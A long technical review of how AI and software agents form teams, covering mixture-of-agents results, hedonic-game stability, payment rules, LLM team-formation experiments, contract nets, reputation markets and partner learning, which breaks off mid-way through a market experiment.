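Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, seemed to make a strong case for mixing models. They had several models draft answers and another model combine the drafts. Using only open models, the mixture scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, while GPT-4o scored 57.5%.

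In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) kept the design but took all the drafts from one model. It scored 65.7% with six drafts from the strongest of six open models, compared with 59.1% with one draft from each of the six. The strongest model scored 53.1% alone, while the six averaged 37.3%, so mixing models brought in many worse drafts.

A further experiment used three specialists, in general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each subject, six samples from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures tested. For code, the repeated specialist scored 50.8% and the best mixture 47.0%. Choosing the right specialist requires the planner to know which kind of question is coming. When the questions came from all three subjects and the planner had to use the same drafters throughout, the two best mixtures beat six samples from the best all-round model, but only by 0.35 and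 0.17 points.

Li and colleagues found that better drafts and more varied drafts were both associated with better results across about 70 combinations of models and settings. On a common scale, quality had 1.4 times as much weight as diversity for general knowledge, 1.7 times for mathematics and 3.2 times for code. Adding a second model can help if it is about as good as the first. After 30 samples from Qwen2, adding Llama 3.1, which was equally accurate on general knowledge, raised accuracy by about 2%. Adding a model that was 5% weaker lowered accuracy by more than 1.5%.

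Mixing models can also protect a planner that isn't sure which one is best. Alone, Llama 3.1 scored 66.4% on general knowledge and Qwen2 66.2%, a difference that a small test could easily miss. Six samples from Llama 3.1 led to 71.3%, and six from Qwen2 to 69.0%. Three from each led to 70.7%, which is 0.6 points below the better choice and 1.7 points above the worse one.

Teng and colleagues' results seem to contradict the case for a single model. Their best model, sampled three times with a majority vote, scored 71.9%, while the three most accurate models scored 74.8% when their probabilities were averaged. But three random models, combined the same way, scored only 70.0%, so the two studies may disagree because of how the planner chose the mixture. Li and colleagues' six-model mixture included every model in the pool, however weak, so it was closer to a random team than to a selected one.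 The studies also used different tasks, which matters because samples of a written answer can contribute different material to a combined draft, while samples of a multiple-choice answer can only add votes.

*When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that both sides of the mixture dispute overlooked the step that combines the drafts. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues each had a model merge the drafts and never varied that step. According to the paper, a mixture beats a single model if the step is good enough at recognising the better drafts, and loses otherwise.

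Whether a mixture of models beats repeated samples from one strong model can depend on how reliably the combining step finds the best draft. Suppose it finds the best draft with probability s and otherwise picks one at random. If the mixture's drafts have an average quality of 50 and a best of 80, while the strong model's drafts have an average of 60 and a best of 70, the expected quality is 50 + 30s for the mixture and 60 + 10s for the strong model. The mixture is therefore better only when s is above one half.

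Teams of language models may well fall on the wrong side of such a threshold, since those in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) matched or beat their average member but not their best one. The Go simulations point the same way, because diversity mattered more when the tie-breaking rule identified the right expert. Teng and colleagues' figures are less clear. C²-MAS added 0.8 points with stacking, 0.7 with plain averaging, and 0.35 with another rule that, like stacking, learned from practice questions.

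## When do agents that choose for themselves settle into stable teams?

A planner may find the best teams but be unable to keep them together if the agents are free to leave. Agents that choose for themselves may keep switching teams, or they may settle into teams that are worse than the planner's.

Researchers usually study this question with hedonic games, a model of agents' rankings that goes back to Drèze and Greenberg. Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, credits Banerjee and co-authors (2001) and Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002) with introducing and analysing the main definitions of stability.

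### Who may move and who may object

Each definition rules out a different kind of move:

- **Nash stability:** no agent would gain by moving to another existing team or by going off alone. Nobody can refuse the move.
- **Individual stability:** no agent can make such a move without leaving somebody in its new team worse off. The new team has a veto.
- **Contractual individual stability:** the old team has a veto as well.
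- **Core stability:** no group of agents could form a new team in which every one of them would be better off. Nobody outside the group can object.

The three agents from the planner's problem are worth 6, 2 and 3 alone. The pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are worth 10, 8 and 6, and all three agents together are worth 12. Suppose every team shares its value equally.

| Partition | Shares of agents 1, 2, 3 | Total | A move that would break it |
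|---|---|---|---|
| everyone alone | 6, 2, 3 | 11 | 2 joins 3 and gets 3 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 5, 5, 3 | 13 | 1 leaves and gets 6 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 4, 2, 4 | 10 | 1 leaves and gets 6 |
| {1}, {2, 3} | 6, 3, 3 | 12 | 2 joins 1 and gets 5, if 1 can't refuse |
| all three together | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 1 leaves and gets 6 |

The best partition is unstable because agent 1 gets 5 in it but would get 6 alone. No partition is Nash-stable, so agents that can move at will may keep repeating the same moves. Agent 2 joins agent 1, agent 1 leaves, and agent 2 joins it again.

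If teams can refuse newcomers, the partition {1}, {2, 3} is stable, with a total of 12 instead of 13. Agents 2 and 3 would each gain by joining agent 1, but agent 1 would lose by accepting either of them. This is the only individually stable partition. If all three agents are alone, for example, the partition is unstable because agent 2 can join agent 3, which earns 3 either way and so would not object.

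If leaving also requires the old team's consent, the best partition is stable, because agent 2 would fall from 5 to 2 if agent 1 left and so refuses consent. According to Suksompong, Ballester proved in 2004 that every hedonic game has at least one partition stable in this sense. The guarantee is weak, since stability may depend on keeping agents in teams they want to leave. In this example, the full team of three is stable under the same rule, and so is the partition {1}, {2, 3}.

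One core-stable partition pairs agents 2 and 3 and leaves agent 1 alone, and the only other leaves every agent alone. The second is core-stable because a group breaks away only if all its members gain, and agent 3 gains nothing by pairing with agent 2. A partition can therefore be stable against breakaway groups but unstable when a single agent can move.

The right definition of stability depends on the system's rules. Nash stability suits a shared workspace that any agent can enter, and individual stability suits teams that vet newcomers. Core stability matters when agents can talk among themselves and leave together.

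### A stable partition under equal shares

When everyone in a team gets an equal share, at least one stable partition exists, and Suksompong gives a simple rule for finding it. The team with the highest share per member forms first, with ties going to the largest team, and the same step is repeated with the remaining agents.

In the example, agent 1 alone has the highest share, 6. Among the others, agent 3 alone and the pair {2, 3} tie at 3, so the pair forms under the rule. The resulting teams are {1} and {2, 3}.

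This partition is always core-stable and individually stable. Members of the first team can't do better anywhere, so they never join a breakaway group. Members of any later team could do better only with someone from an earlier one. An agent may still want to join an earlier team, but its arrival would make the members worse off, because otherwise the rule would have chosen the larger team.

Caskurlu and Kizilkaya (2022), in *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, prove that some partition is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other partition would help one agent without hurting another. Finding a partition with all three properties is NP-hard even if teams have at most three members, but a fast method exists if they have at most two.

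### Payments that hold a team together

Equal sharing breaks up the best partition in the example. Agents 1 and 2 produce 10 together but only 8 apart, so an unequal split could make both better off staying together.

Now let the members of a team pay one another. Agent 1 needs at least 6, which it could earn alone. Agent 2 needs at least 3, because it could produce 6 with agent 3 and leave agent 3 with the 3 it already earns. Any split that gives agent 1 between 6 and 7 will therefore work, such as 6.5 for agent 1 and 3.5 for agent 2:

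| Possible breakaway team | What it could produce | What its members already get |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 6.5 |
| {2} | 2 | 3.5 |
| {3} | 3 | 3 |
| {1, 3} | 8 | 9.5 |
| {2, 3} | 6 | 6.5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 12 | 13 |

In a game with transfers, payments are in the core if no group can produce more than its members already receive, so no group can make all its members better off by leaving. For a team made up of the set of all agents, N, *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (2026) defines the core as the payments that add up to v(N) and give the members of every smaller group S at least v(S) in total, where v is the value a group can produce.

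Such payments can make a partition stable only if no other partition has a greater total. Suppose the agents settled on {1}, {2, 3}, which produces 12. The teams in the best partition would produce 13 between them, so at least one of those teams could produce more than its members currently receive in total. Its members would then leave their current teams to form that one.

A fixed payment rule can sometimes replace bargaining. The Shapley value pays each member its average contribution over all the orders in which the team could assemble. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses it to guide payments among self-interested LLM agents. In a team of two, each agent gets the average of what it is worth alone and what it adds to the other. In the example, agent 1 would get (6 + 8)/2 = 7 and agent 2 would get (2 + 4)/2 = 3. If every team paid its members this way, the division into {1, 2} and {3} would be both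 Nash-stable and core-stable.

Paying agents their Shapley values can also fail to keep a team stable. In one game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the Shapley value gives two agents 1/6 each and a third 2/3, while the only payments in the core give everything to the third. These figures arise if agent 3 can produce a total of 1 with either of the others and nobody can produce anything without it. Under the Shapley value, agents 1 and 3 together get 5/6, so they could gain by dropping agent 2 and sharing the full 1.

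Sometimes no way of dividing the payment makes a team stable. Suppose any two agents can do a job worth 6, a third adds nothing and nobody can do it alone. If agents 1 and 2 split the 6 equally, agent 3 can offer one of them 4 and keep 2. The agent left out can then make a better offer. For a division to be stable, every pair must receive at least 6, so the three agents would need at least 9 between them, but they have only 6.

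*From Individual to Shared Ownership* describes operators who invest together, a case in which the core always contains at least one set of payments. The operators pool their resources, and a linear programme finds the most valuable use of the pool. They can price each resource by how much a little more of it would add to the total value, then pay each operator for what it contributed. Any smaller group is then paid at least as much as it could produce by itself, so it has no reason to leave.

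### The prices of stability and anarchy

Two ratios measure how much value a system may lose by letting agents choose. The price of stability is the best possible total divided by the total of the best stable partition. The price of anarchy uses the worst stable partition instead. With equal shares and core stability, the price of stability in the example is 13/12 (about 1.08) and the price of anarchy is 13/11 (about 1.18). With transfers, both are 1, because only the best partition can be stable.

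Caskurlu and Kizilkaya show that the worst case is much worse. With equal shares and core stability, both prices can get arbitrarily close to n, the number of agents. Suppose ten agents produce 10 together, so each gets 1. Agent 1 would earn 1.01 alone, and every other team is worth nothing. Agent 1 therefore leaves, and the total falls from 10 to 1.01. Paying agent 1 an extra 0.01 would have prevented this.

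The loss can't exceed a factor of n. Let W be the total in a core-stable partition. If the best partition produced more than n × W, at least one agent would get more than W in it, and so would all its teammates. No agent gets more than W in the stable partition, so these agents would all leave to form that team, which contradicts core stability.

This guarantee is weak, but Caskurlu and Kizilkaya also prove that no fast method can guarantee a factor substantially better than n for these games, unless fast methods exist for NP-complete problems.

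Paying agents for what they contribute can give a far better guarantee. *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2010) studies three payment rules. The first pays each agent what it adds to its current team, the second what it added when it joined, and the third its Shapley value. If the number of teams is fixed, an extra member never lowers a team's value, and a member adds less to a larger team, then a Nash-stable partition always exists and produces at least half the best possible total value.

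The argument is simplest for the first rule. In a Nash-stable partition, no agent would get a larger reward by moving to the team it belongs to in the best partition, so its current reward is at least what it would add there. Because members add less to larger teams, the sum of these individual contributions is at least the gain from moving all the agents at once. The total reward is therefore at least the best total minus the current total. Since the total reward can't exceed the current total, the current total must be at least half the best.

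Agents can also get close to this level quickly. Under the first two rules, if the agent with the most to gain always moves next, 20 agents need at most 30 moves to reach 47.5% of the best total. This result depends on the conditions, which the three-agent example does not meet because agent 2 is worth 2 alone but adds 4 when it joins agent 1.

### When agents score one another

In additively separable games, another standard class, each agent gives every other agent a score and judges a team by the sum of the scores it gave its teammates. Suksompong recounts Bogomolnaia and Jackson's result that a Nash-stable partition always exists if, in every pair of agents, the two give each other the same score.

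When an agent gains by changing teams, its old and new teammates together gain the same amount, so a gain of 3 for the agent raises the total score by 6. The number of partitions is finite, so the total can't keep rising and the moves eventually stop. The partition with the highest total is always Nash-stable, because any move that benefited an agent would raise the total further. The price of stability is therefore 1.

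The price of anarchy, the ratio of the best total score to the worst stable one, has no upper limit. Suppose a and b score each other 10, as do c and d. Agents a and c score each other 1, as do b and d. Agents a and d score each other −10, as do b and c. The best partition is {a, b}, {c, d}, with a total of 40, but {a, c}, {b, d} is also Nash-stable, with a total of only 4. If a leaves c to join b, it also joins d, so its score falls from 1 to 0. Replacing each 10 with 1,000 and each −10 with −1,000 raises the ratio between the two totals from 10 to 1,000.

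Agents a and b could escape by leaving together, a move covered by core stability but not by Nash stability. But some games of this kind have no core-stable partition, even when scores are mutual. Deciding whether one exists is believed to be harder than an NP-complete problem.

Averaging the scores instead of adding them limits the loss but doesn't remove it. In *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (2018), agents stand in a line and value only their immediate neighbours, at 1 each. Ten agents can form five neighbouring pairs, for a total of 10. They can also remain in a single team with a total of 2, because an agent that leaves alone gets nothing. For non-negative scores, the best possible total in these games is at most n − 1 times the worst stable total (a ratio called the price of anarchy), where n is the number of agents.

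Even when a Nash-stable partition must exist, agents may take a very long time to find it. Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, study how the difficulty depends on who can veto a move. When two agents always give each other the same score and no one can veto a move, there is no known fast general method for finding a Nash-stable partition. If their scores can differ, such a partition may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete.

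### Do language models settle?

Guo and colleagues tested whether six agents would settle into stable teams when they chose whom to join. Two agents ran on each of three 2024 models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents answered questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, they saw how they were divided into teams and decided whether to stay or move, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

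The researchers then asked each agent whether it would prefer any other team, or working alone. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer. If no agent wanted to move, they counted the partition as Nash-stable.

The experiment covered 2,400 episodes, 400 under each of six conditions. The structured prompt had the agent compare the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each team's performance and coordination overhead, and then state a preference. Consistency is how often an agent gives the same answer when it repeats a comparison.

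| How agents chose | Stable episodes | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random teams | 28.3% | not reported | 58% |
| Greedy rule | 52.1% | 0.71 | 69% |
| Direct questions | 41.8% | 0.64 | 72% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 75% |
| Majority of several reasoning attempts | 62.7% | 0.79 | 77% |
| Structured prompt | 73.2% | 0.86 | 81% |

With the structured prompt, groups that mixed the three models were the most accurate but not the most stable. They settled into stable teams in 73.2% of episodes, compared with 81.2% for Claude-only groups, 78.5% for GPT-4-only groups and 62.3% for Llama-only groups. Stability fell as groups grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

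Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency affects stability more than the quality of the agents' judgement does. Across five conditions, consistency predicts the stability rate almost perfectly, but their measure of quality rises and falls almost exactly with consistency, so this comparison can't separate the two. Their tests of temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random as it is raised, also count against a simple link between consistency and stability. The structured prompt at temperature 0.7 and direct questions at temperature 0 both had a consistency of 0.64, but 54.3% of episodes were stable with the structured prompt, compared with 41.8% with direct questions.

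### Which game did the agents play?

Under the paper's formula, a team of k agents has a value equal to the average of its best skill levels minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3, and the members share that value equally.

In the paper's worked example, agent 1 gets about 0.31 alone, three times the 0.10 it gets in a pair with agent 2.

The same is true of the six agents in the experiment. Their published skill levels give these payoffs:

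| Team size | Payoff per member under the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| 2 | at most 0.19 |
| 3 | at most 0.04 |
| 4 or more | negative |

Every agent in a team would therefore gain by leaving, and the only Nash-stable partition has all six working alone. Better partners wouldn't help, because even two agents with perfect scores in every skill would get only 0.32 each. Without the coordination cost, the best pair would still get only about 0.38 each, while every agent would get at least 0.66 alone. The formula divides skill among team members, as if two agents who answered a question together each got half a correct answer.

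The agents in the experiment formed teams, averaging 2.1 members in six-agent games. In one episode that the paper presents as a success, a GPT-4 agent joined a team of two because its skill in mathematics complemented their factual knowledge, but the agent's payoff under the formula fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

The baselines show the same mismatch. Six agents can form 203 partitions, and only one is stable under the formula, so a partition picked uniformly at random should be stable about 0.5% of the time, but the reported rate is 28.3%. A greedy rule that followed the formula would break up every team within a few moves and always end in the stable partition, but the greedy baseline is reported as stable only 52.1% of the time.

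The likely explanation is that the agents were judging a different game from the one in the paper. The structured prompt gives them skill levels but leaves them to estimate the coordination costs. The stability check then relies on the preferences they state, without comparing their answers with the formula. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the agents' stated preferences settle, not how often the agents reach the equilibrium of the paper's game.

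Stated preferences are enough for some purposes, such as when an operator wants agents to stop asking to switch teams and start working. The structured prompt seems to help with that, and the agents also answered more questions correctly under it. But a model that always said it wanted to stay would score 100% on this test, even in a bad team.

The difference between the formula's values and the real payoffs matters more if somebody pays the agents by results. A team that looks stable under the formula may break up once its members, or their owners, see what they actually earn. The prices of stability and anarchy don't apply either, because they compare partitions that are stable under the real payoffs. Nor do the paper's guarantees, which are for agents who respond, with some errors, to the formula's values.

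*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a later doctoral thesis, reports the same 73.2%, 58.4% and 41.8%, but for games with 4, 8 and 16 agents instead of six, which adds uncertainty about the figures. The thesis also gives a theoretical guarantee that the partition will be stable with probability at least 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents, ε is an agent's error rate and η allows for games that require looking further ahead. With the thesis's estimate of 0.157 for GPT-4's error rate, this lower bound falls below zero at seven agents, so it is uninformative for groups of 8 or 16.

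### Newer models

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 received the preferences of two groups of agents and had to match them in stable pairs. It succeeded in 56 of 60 attempts at small problems that had a solution, usually by starting with a standard matching algorithm and then repairing pairs that would have broken up. A recent model can therefore find a stable arrangement when given every agent's preferences, but here it acted as a planner with no stake in the result.

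In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), LLM agents chose partners who differed in personality but had equal capabilities. Agents with no assigned personality mostly chose conscientious partners, but conscientious agents tended to choose vigilant or open ones. Preferences like these could make teams unstable, since an agent may want a partner who prefers someone else. The experiment measured the agents' choices but did not test whether the resulting teams would last.

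Whether an LLM agent benefits from a partner depends on the task. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of a model half the information each and compared them with one copy that had all of it. Across 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs usually did worse. The weakest models lost about half their success rate, while stronger ones lost less. An agent that already has all the information may therefore do better alone, but one with only half would still need a partner on these tasks, because neither half was enough to solve them.

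A direct test of stability would measure what each possible team achieves, reward the agents accordingly and then let them choose their teams. Six agents can form only 63 possible teams, so testing each team on 200 questions would take 12,600 attempts. Researchers could then check the agents' final partition against both the measured payoffs and their stated preferences.

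## How do agents find and learn about partners without a planner?

Most of the stability results above assume that agents know what each team would be worth to them. In practice, an agent may know only its own skills and have some experience with a few other agents. Several methods let agents form teams from this local knowledge, without a planner's complete table of values. With these methods, agents spend time searching, some teams fail to form, and agents may stick with familiar partners when better ones are available.

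### Sharing out the planner's work

Cooperative agents can do the planner's calculation between them. Shehory and Kraus (1998), in *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, study agents that have a set of tasks and need to attach a group to each one. A simple version of their approach works as follows:

1. The agents agree on a maximum team size, k.
2. They divide up the list of possible teams, so that only one agent calculates each team's value.
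3. Each agent announces the best team on its list, judged by value per member.
4. The best of the announced teams forms and takes its task.
5. The remaining agents update their values, since that task and those partners are no longer available, and return to step 3.

With twenty agents and at most three per team, each agent could join 191 different teams and would have to evaluate them all if the work were not shared. If the agents divided the full list of 1,350 possible teams among themselves, each would evaluate about 68.

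Teams form in the same order as in the rule for finding a stable partition under equal shares, so the earlier three-agent example again ends in {1}, {2, 3}, with a total one below the best possible.

If no team has a negative value, this rule produces at least 1/k of the highest total value that teams of up to k members can reach. This is because a new team of m members takes them from at most m teams in the best partition. None of those teams had a higher value per member than the new team, and none has more than k members, so together they are worth at most k times as much as the new team.

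A smaller limit k on team size gives a better guarantee, but only relative to the best result that teams of up to k agents could achieve. Suppose ten agents produce 100 together but only 1 each in any smaller team. With a limit of three, they produce 10 in total, which is the best possible within the limit but a tenth of what they could produce without it.

### Announce, bid, award

The method above still needs somebody who knows enough to calculate each team's value. The contract net, which Reid Smith described in 1980, avoids this by letting capable agents identify themselves. An agent with a task announces it, agents that could do it send bids, and the announcer awards the task to the best bidder. The winner can split the task and announce the parts in the same way, adding another layer to the team. The blackboard system described at the start of this report uses the first two steps but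 has no award, since every helper that volunteers can contribute.

Awarding tasks one at a time can raise the total cost. Suppose agent A can do job 1 at a cost of 2 and job 2 at a cost of 3, while agent B can do them at costs of 3 and 10. If job 1 comes first, A wins it with the lower bid. A is then busy, so B has to do job 2, and the total cost is 12. Giving job 1 to B and job 2 to A would have cost 6, but nobody knew about job 2 when job 1 was awarded.

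Peleteiro, Burguillo and colleagues (2015), in *Using reputation and adaptive coalitions to support collaboration in competitive environments*, use a contract net to build teams in a simulated crowdsourcing market with 225 agents. Some agents are mediators, each leading a coalition of workers. A single contractor hands out customers' tasks, each of which has a deadline and needs eight workers. The process is:

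1. The contractor announces a task to all the mediators.
2. Each mediator looks for the eight available workers with the best reputations. It asks its own coalition first and approaches outsiders only if it doesn't have enough workers.
3. A worker with offers from elsewhere decides whether to stay in its coalition or join the one with the highest reputation.
4. Each mediator with a full team tells the contractor that it can meet the deadline. It doesn't quote a price.
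5. The contractor usually chooses the coalition with the highest reputation, but 1% of the time it chooses at random.
6. After the work, the contractor rates the coalition and the mediator rates each worker, with lower ratings for longer delays.

Much of the searching is wasted. If five mediators each assemble a team of eight for the same task, they reserve 40 workers and then release 32 of them.

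The formula for updating a reputation is

new reputation = 0.7 × latest rating + 0.3 × old reputation

If a worker with a reputation of 0.9 receives a rating of 0.5, its reputation falls to 0.62. A perfect rating of 1 on its next job raises it back to about 0.89. Reputation therefore drops quickly when a worker gets worse, but one good job can largely hide a bad record.

A worker stays in its coalition with a probability equal to the average of the coalition's reputation and the share of the coalition's available work that the worker has been getting. With a reputation of 0.8 and a share of 0.3, for example, it stays with probability 0.55. Workers can also start their own coalitions, and become more likely to do so after a long time without work or without a break. A mediator is more likely to disband its coalition when it estimates that it would have earned more as a worker.

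In the main test, reliable workers had a basic probability of 0.9 of finishing on time, and unreliable workers had one of 0.1. The coalitions finished more than 80% of tasks on time when about 40% of workers were reliable, and more than 90% when over half were.

These percentages are relative to the best result attainable, so the share of all tasks finished on time was lower. A task is on time only if all eight workers are. In this model, workers become more punctual as they keep working with the same coalition, but even a reliable worker with the best possible record of collaboration has only a 0.92 probability of being on time. If delays are independent, the probability that eight such workers all finish on time is 0.92⁸, or about 0.51. By that estimate, the reported 80% corresponds to about 41% of all tasks.

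The ratings of individual workers mattered most. When half the workers were reliable, these ratings alone increased the number of on-time tasks by about 30%, while ratings of coalitions alone increased it by about 4%. A coalition that picks its workers at random can do well on one task and badly on the next, so its past record is a poor predictor of how it will do next. Using both kinds of rating gave about 30% more on-time tasks than using individual ratings alone.

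Letting coalitions form and disband also helped, keeping the on-time figure at about 95% whatever the workload, because the number of coalitions followed demand. A market that started with one coalition grew to eight when the workload was 8, and a market that started with ten shrank to five when the workload was 5. When the number of coalitions was fixed, tasks went undone once every mediator was busy, since each could handle only one task at a time.

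This market has no planner, but it has a central record of reputations and a contractor that awards every task. The market can also shut agents out. When there was just enough work for the reliable workers, the unreliable ones soon got almost none. Excluding them made sense in the simulation because a worker's basic reliability never changed, but a worker that had improved would have had little chance to show it.

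### Learning from shared work

Without a shared record, agents must rely on their own experience. *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) models agents that know their own abilities but have only probabilistic beliefs about everyone else's. In each round, the agents bargain over who will work together, which project each team will do and what share of the reward each member will get. The teams then carry out their projects, and each agent uses the result to update its beliefs about its teammates, but learns nothing about agents in other teams.

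One of their examples has a good carpenter who needs an electrician, here called X or Y. An ambitious project pays 1,000 if it succeeds and a moderate one pays 500. A failed project pays nothing. The table shows the carpenter's beliefs and the chances of success:

| Electrician's ability | Belief about X | Belief about Y | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
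| Good | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Bad | 30% | 20% | 10% | 70% |

An ambitious project with Y has an expected reward of (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) × 1,000 = 540. A moderate project with Y is worth 415, and the best option with X is an ambitious project worth 430. The carpenter therefore tries an ambitious project with Y.

If the project with Y fails, the carpenter multiplies each belief about Y by the chance that an electrician of that ability would have failed. This gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for good, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for medium and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for bad. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives new beliefs of 22%, 39% and 39%. The best project with Y is now a moderate one worth 391, so X looks better at 430.

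This is the right choice for the next project, but it may be wrong in the long run. Even a good electrician fails an ambitious project one time in five. Y may be good, but if the carpenter does reasonably well with X, the carpenter may never find out.

### When an unknown partner is worth trying

An agent that considers only the next project always picks the partner with the highest expected reward, which can lower its total reward over many projects. For example, suppose a carpenter earns 400 per project with a familiar electrician. A new electrician has a 0.3 probability of being good. The carpenter would earn 700 per project with the new electrician if they are good and 200 otherwise, and would find out which after one project.

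The expected reward from trying the new electrician is 0.3 × 700 + 0.7 × 200 = 350, which is 50 less than the familiar one gives. Afterwards, the carpenter keeps the new electrician if it is good and otherwise returns to the familiar one, for an average of 0.3 × 700 + 0.7 × 400 = 490 per project. That is 90 more than before, so the trial increases the expected total reward if at least one more project follows.

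Over ten projects, the carpenter can expect 350 + 9 × 490 = 4,760 from trying the new electrician, compared with 4,000 from staying with the familiar partner. The most likely outcome is still a small loss, because with probability 0.7 the new electrician is poor and the carpenter ends up with 3,800.

The calculation assumes that a good partner doesn't ask for more once its ability is known. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier expect that capable agents may be able to claim a larger share over time. If the new electrician's demands left the carpenter with 450 per project instead of 700, the carpenter would earn an average of 4,085 over the ten projects, and the electrician would get most of the benefit of the carpenter finding a good partner.

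Working out the best long-term plan exactly is impractical, because it depends on every result the agent might see and on how the other agents will bargain. The most successful of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's shortcuts adds a bonus to each option, equal to the average gain from learning the truth about it. In the example, learning about the new electrician is worth 0.3 × (700 − 400) = 90, so the new electrician scores 350 + 90 = 440, compared with 400 for the familiar one. The bonus doesn't depend on how many projects remain, so an agent using this shortcut would try the new electrician even on the last project, when the information is useless.

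Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested the shortcut with ten agents that formed companies to bid for software projects. The agents knew one another's roles, such as programmer or designer, but not how good anyone was. The table shows what they earned in the last 50 of 500 rounds, as a percentage of what fully informed agents earned. Agents with misleading beliefs started out 70% sure that each of the others had an ability different from its real one.

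| How agents judged a partnership | Neutral initial beliefs | Misleading initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward plus value of information | 76.9% | 74.5% |
| Reward if each partner has its most likely ability | 70.4% | 55.2% |
| Expected reward from the next project | 62.3% | 57.5% |

The bonus helped in both columns, but even the best learners earned about a quarter less than informed agents after hundreds of rounds. The bonus isn't always the best choice. In a version with five agents and neutral beliefs, agents using it reached 50.2%, while agents that assumed the most likely ability reached 91.7%.

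The agents did well without learning about everyone, because they learned enough about the partners that mattered to them. In the ten-agent test with misleading beliefs, each agent had a belief about each of the nine others, for a total of 90. At the end, only eight of these beliefs gave the correct ability a probability above one half.

The agents could also use what they had learned on new tasks. In another test, five simulated bandits spent 400 rounds on small crimes suited to pairs and then 100 rounds on a train robbery that needed a particular group of three. Agents using the bonus earned the most in both phases.

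Longer bargaining had mixed effects. With later rewards counted for less, agents that negotiated for 50 steps before each project usually accumulated two to four times as much reward as agents limited to a single proposal. By the end of the five-agent tests, however, the single-proposal agents were usually earning more per round. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier explain that agents who reach a stable arrangement have little reason to try other partners, so they may never discover better teams.

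*A solution concept with an exploration bias for repeated stochastic coalitional games* defines acceptable outcomes so that agents sometimes form a low-value team for the information it provides. Such exploration is especially useful when agents and tasks keep changing. Andrejczuk and colleagues describe a model by Chen and co-authors in which agents facing a new task prefer unknown partners to familiar ones whose skills don't fit.

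### Teams within a network

In the work described so far, any agent could approach any other. *Agent-Organized Networks for Dynamic Team Formation* (Gaston and desJardins, 2005) studies agents that can form teams only through their links in a network. Each of the 100 agents has one of ten skills, and each task needs ten agents. A free agent can start a team, and is more likely to do so if many of its neighbours are free. Any other free agent joins if it has a skill the team still needs and at least one of its neighbours is already in the team. Members must then wait until the team is complete or the task expires after ten time steps.

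Under these rules, the shape of the network strongly affects how teams form. If one agent is linked to nine others that have the remaining skills, all nine can join as soon as it does. If the same ten agents are linked in a line, the team can grow only at its ends, and one busy agent cuts off everyone beyond it. Relying on a central agent is also risky, because its neighbours may have no way to work together while it is busy.

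Gaston and desJardins let agents replace their links one at a time, using two different rules:

- **By number of links:** a free agent occasionally drops a random neighbour and connects to a neighbour's neighbour, favouring those with many links. A candidate with nine links is three times as likely to be chosen as one with three.
- **By performance:** an agent compares the share of its teams that filled up with the average for its neighbours. If its own share is lower, it drops the neighbour with the worst record and asks the one with the best record to refer it to another successful agent.

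Across 50 simulations, choosing partners by their number of links nearly doubled the share of tasks for which a full team formed, after about 7,500 time steps of rewiring. Choosing them by performance did almost as well with far fewer changes to the links. Both rules produced networks with a few highly connected agents and short paths between the others.

Most tasks still failed. In one run that used the number of links, the share of tasks with a full team rose from 4.2% to 6.8%. In a run that used performance, with a different starting network, it rose from 7.0% to 14.2%. A shortage of agents doesn't seem to fully explain the failures, because full teams for every task would have occupied only about 50 of the 100 agents at any time. Agents also lost time waiting in teams that never filled up. Bulka, Gaston and desJardins observe in *Local Strategy Learning in Networked Multi-Agent Team Formation*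 that limited local information makes it hard to form teams efficiently even when all the agents cooperate.

Every agent in this model does its job equally well once a team is complete. Agents succeed more often because they have better connections, so the performance rule doesn't identify better workers. In a real system, an agent that used this rule might drop a capable partner because that partner was in a poorly connected part of the network.

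Rewiring can also split the network permanently. Agents find new contacts only through existing ones, so a group that loses its last link to the rest of the network can never reconnect. If the group has fewer than ten members, it can never complete a task. Gaston and desJardins left the problem of reconnecting isolated groups for future work. One solution would be to occasionally introduce agents to random others, much like the random awards in Peleteiro and colleagues' market.

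### Do language models learn whom to choose?

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested whether LLM agents make good use of past experience with a partner. The agents were buyers and sellers, but a buyer choosing a seller faces a choice similar to that of an agent choosing a teammate. All the agents ran on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. In each market, four buyers chose among four expert sellers over 16 rounds. There were 15 markets under each of 16 conditions.

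Each customer had either a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and couldn't tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market earned the customer 1.6. In half the conditions, customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds and remember how each had treated them.

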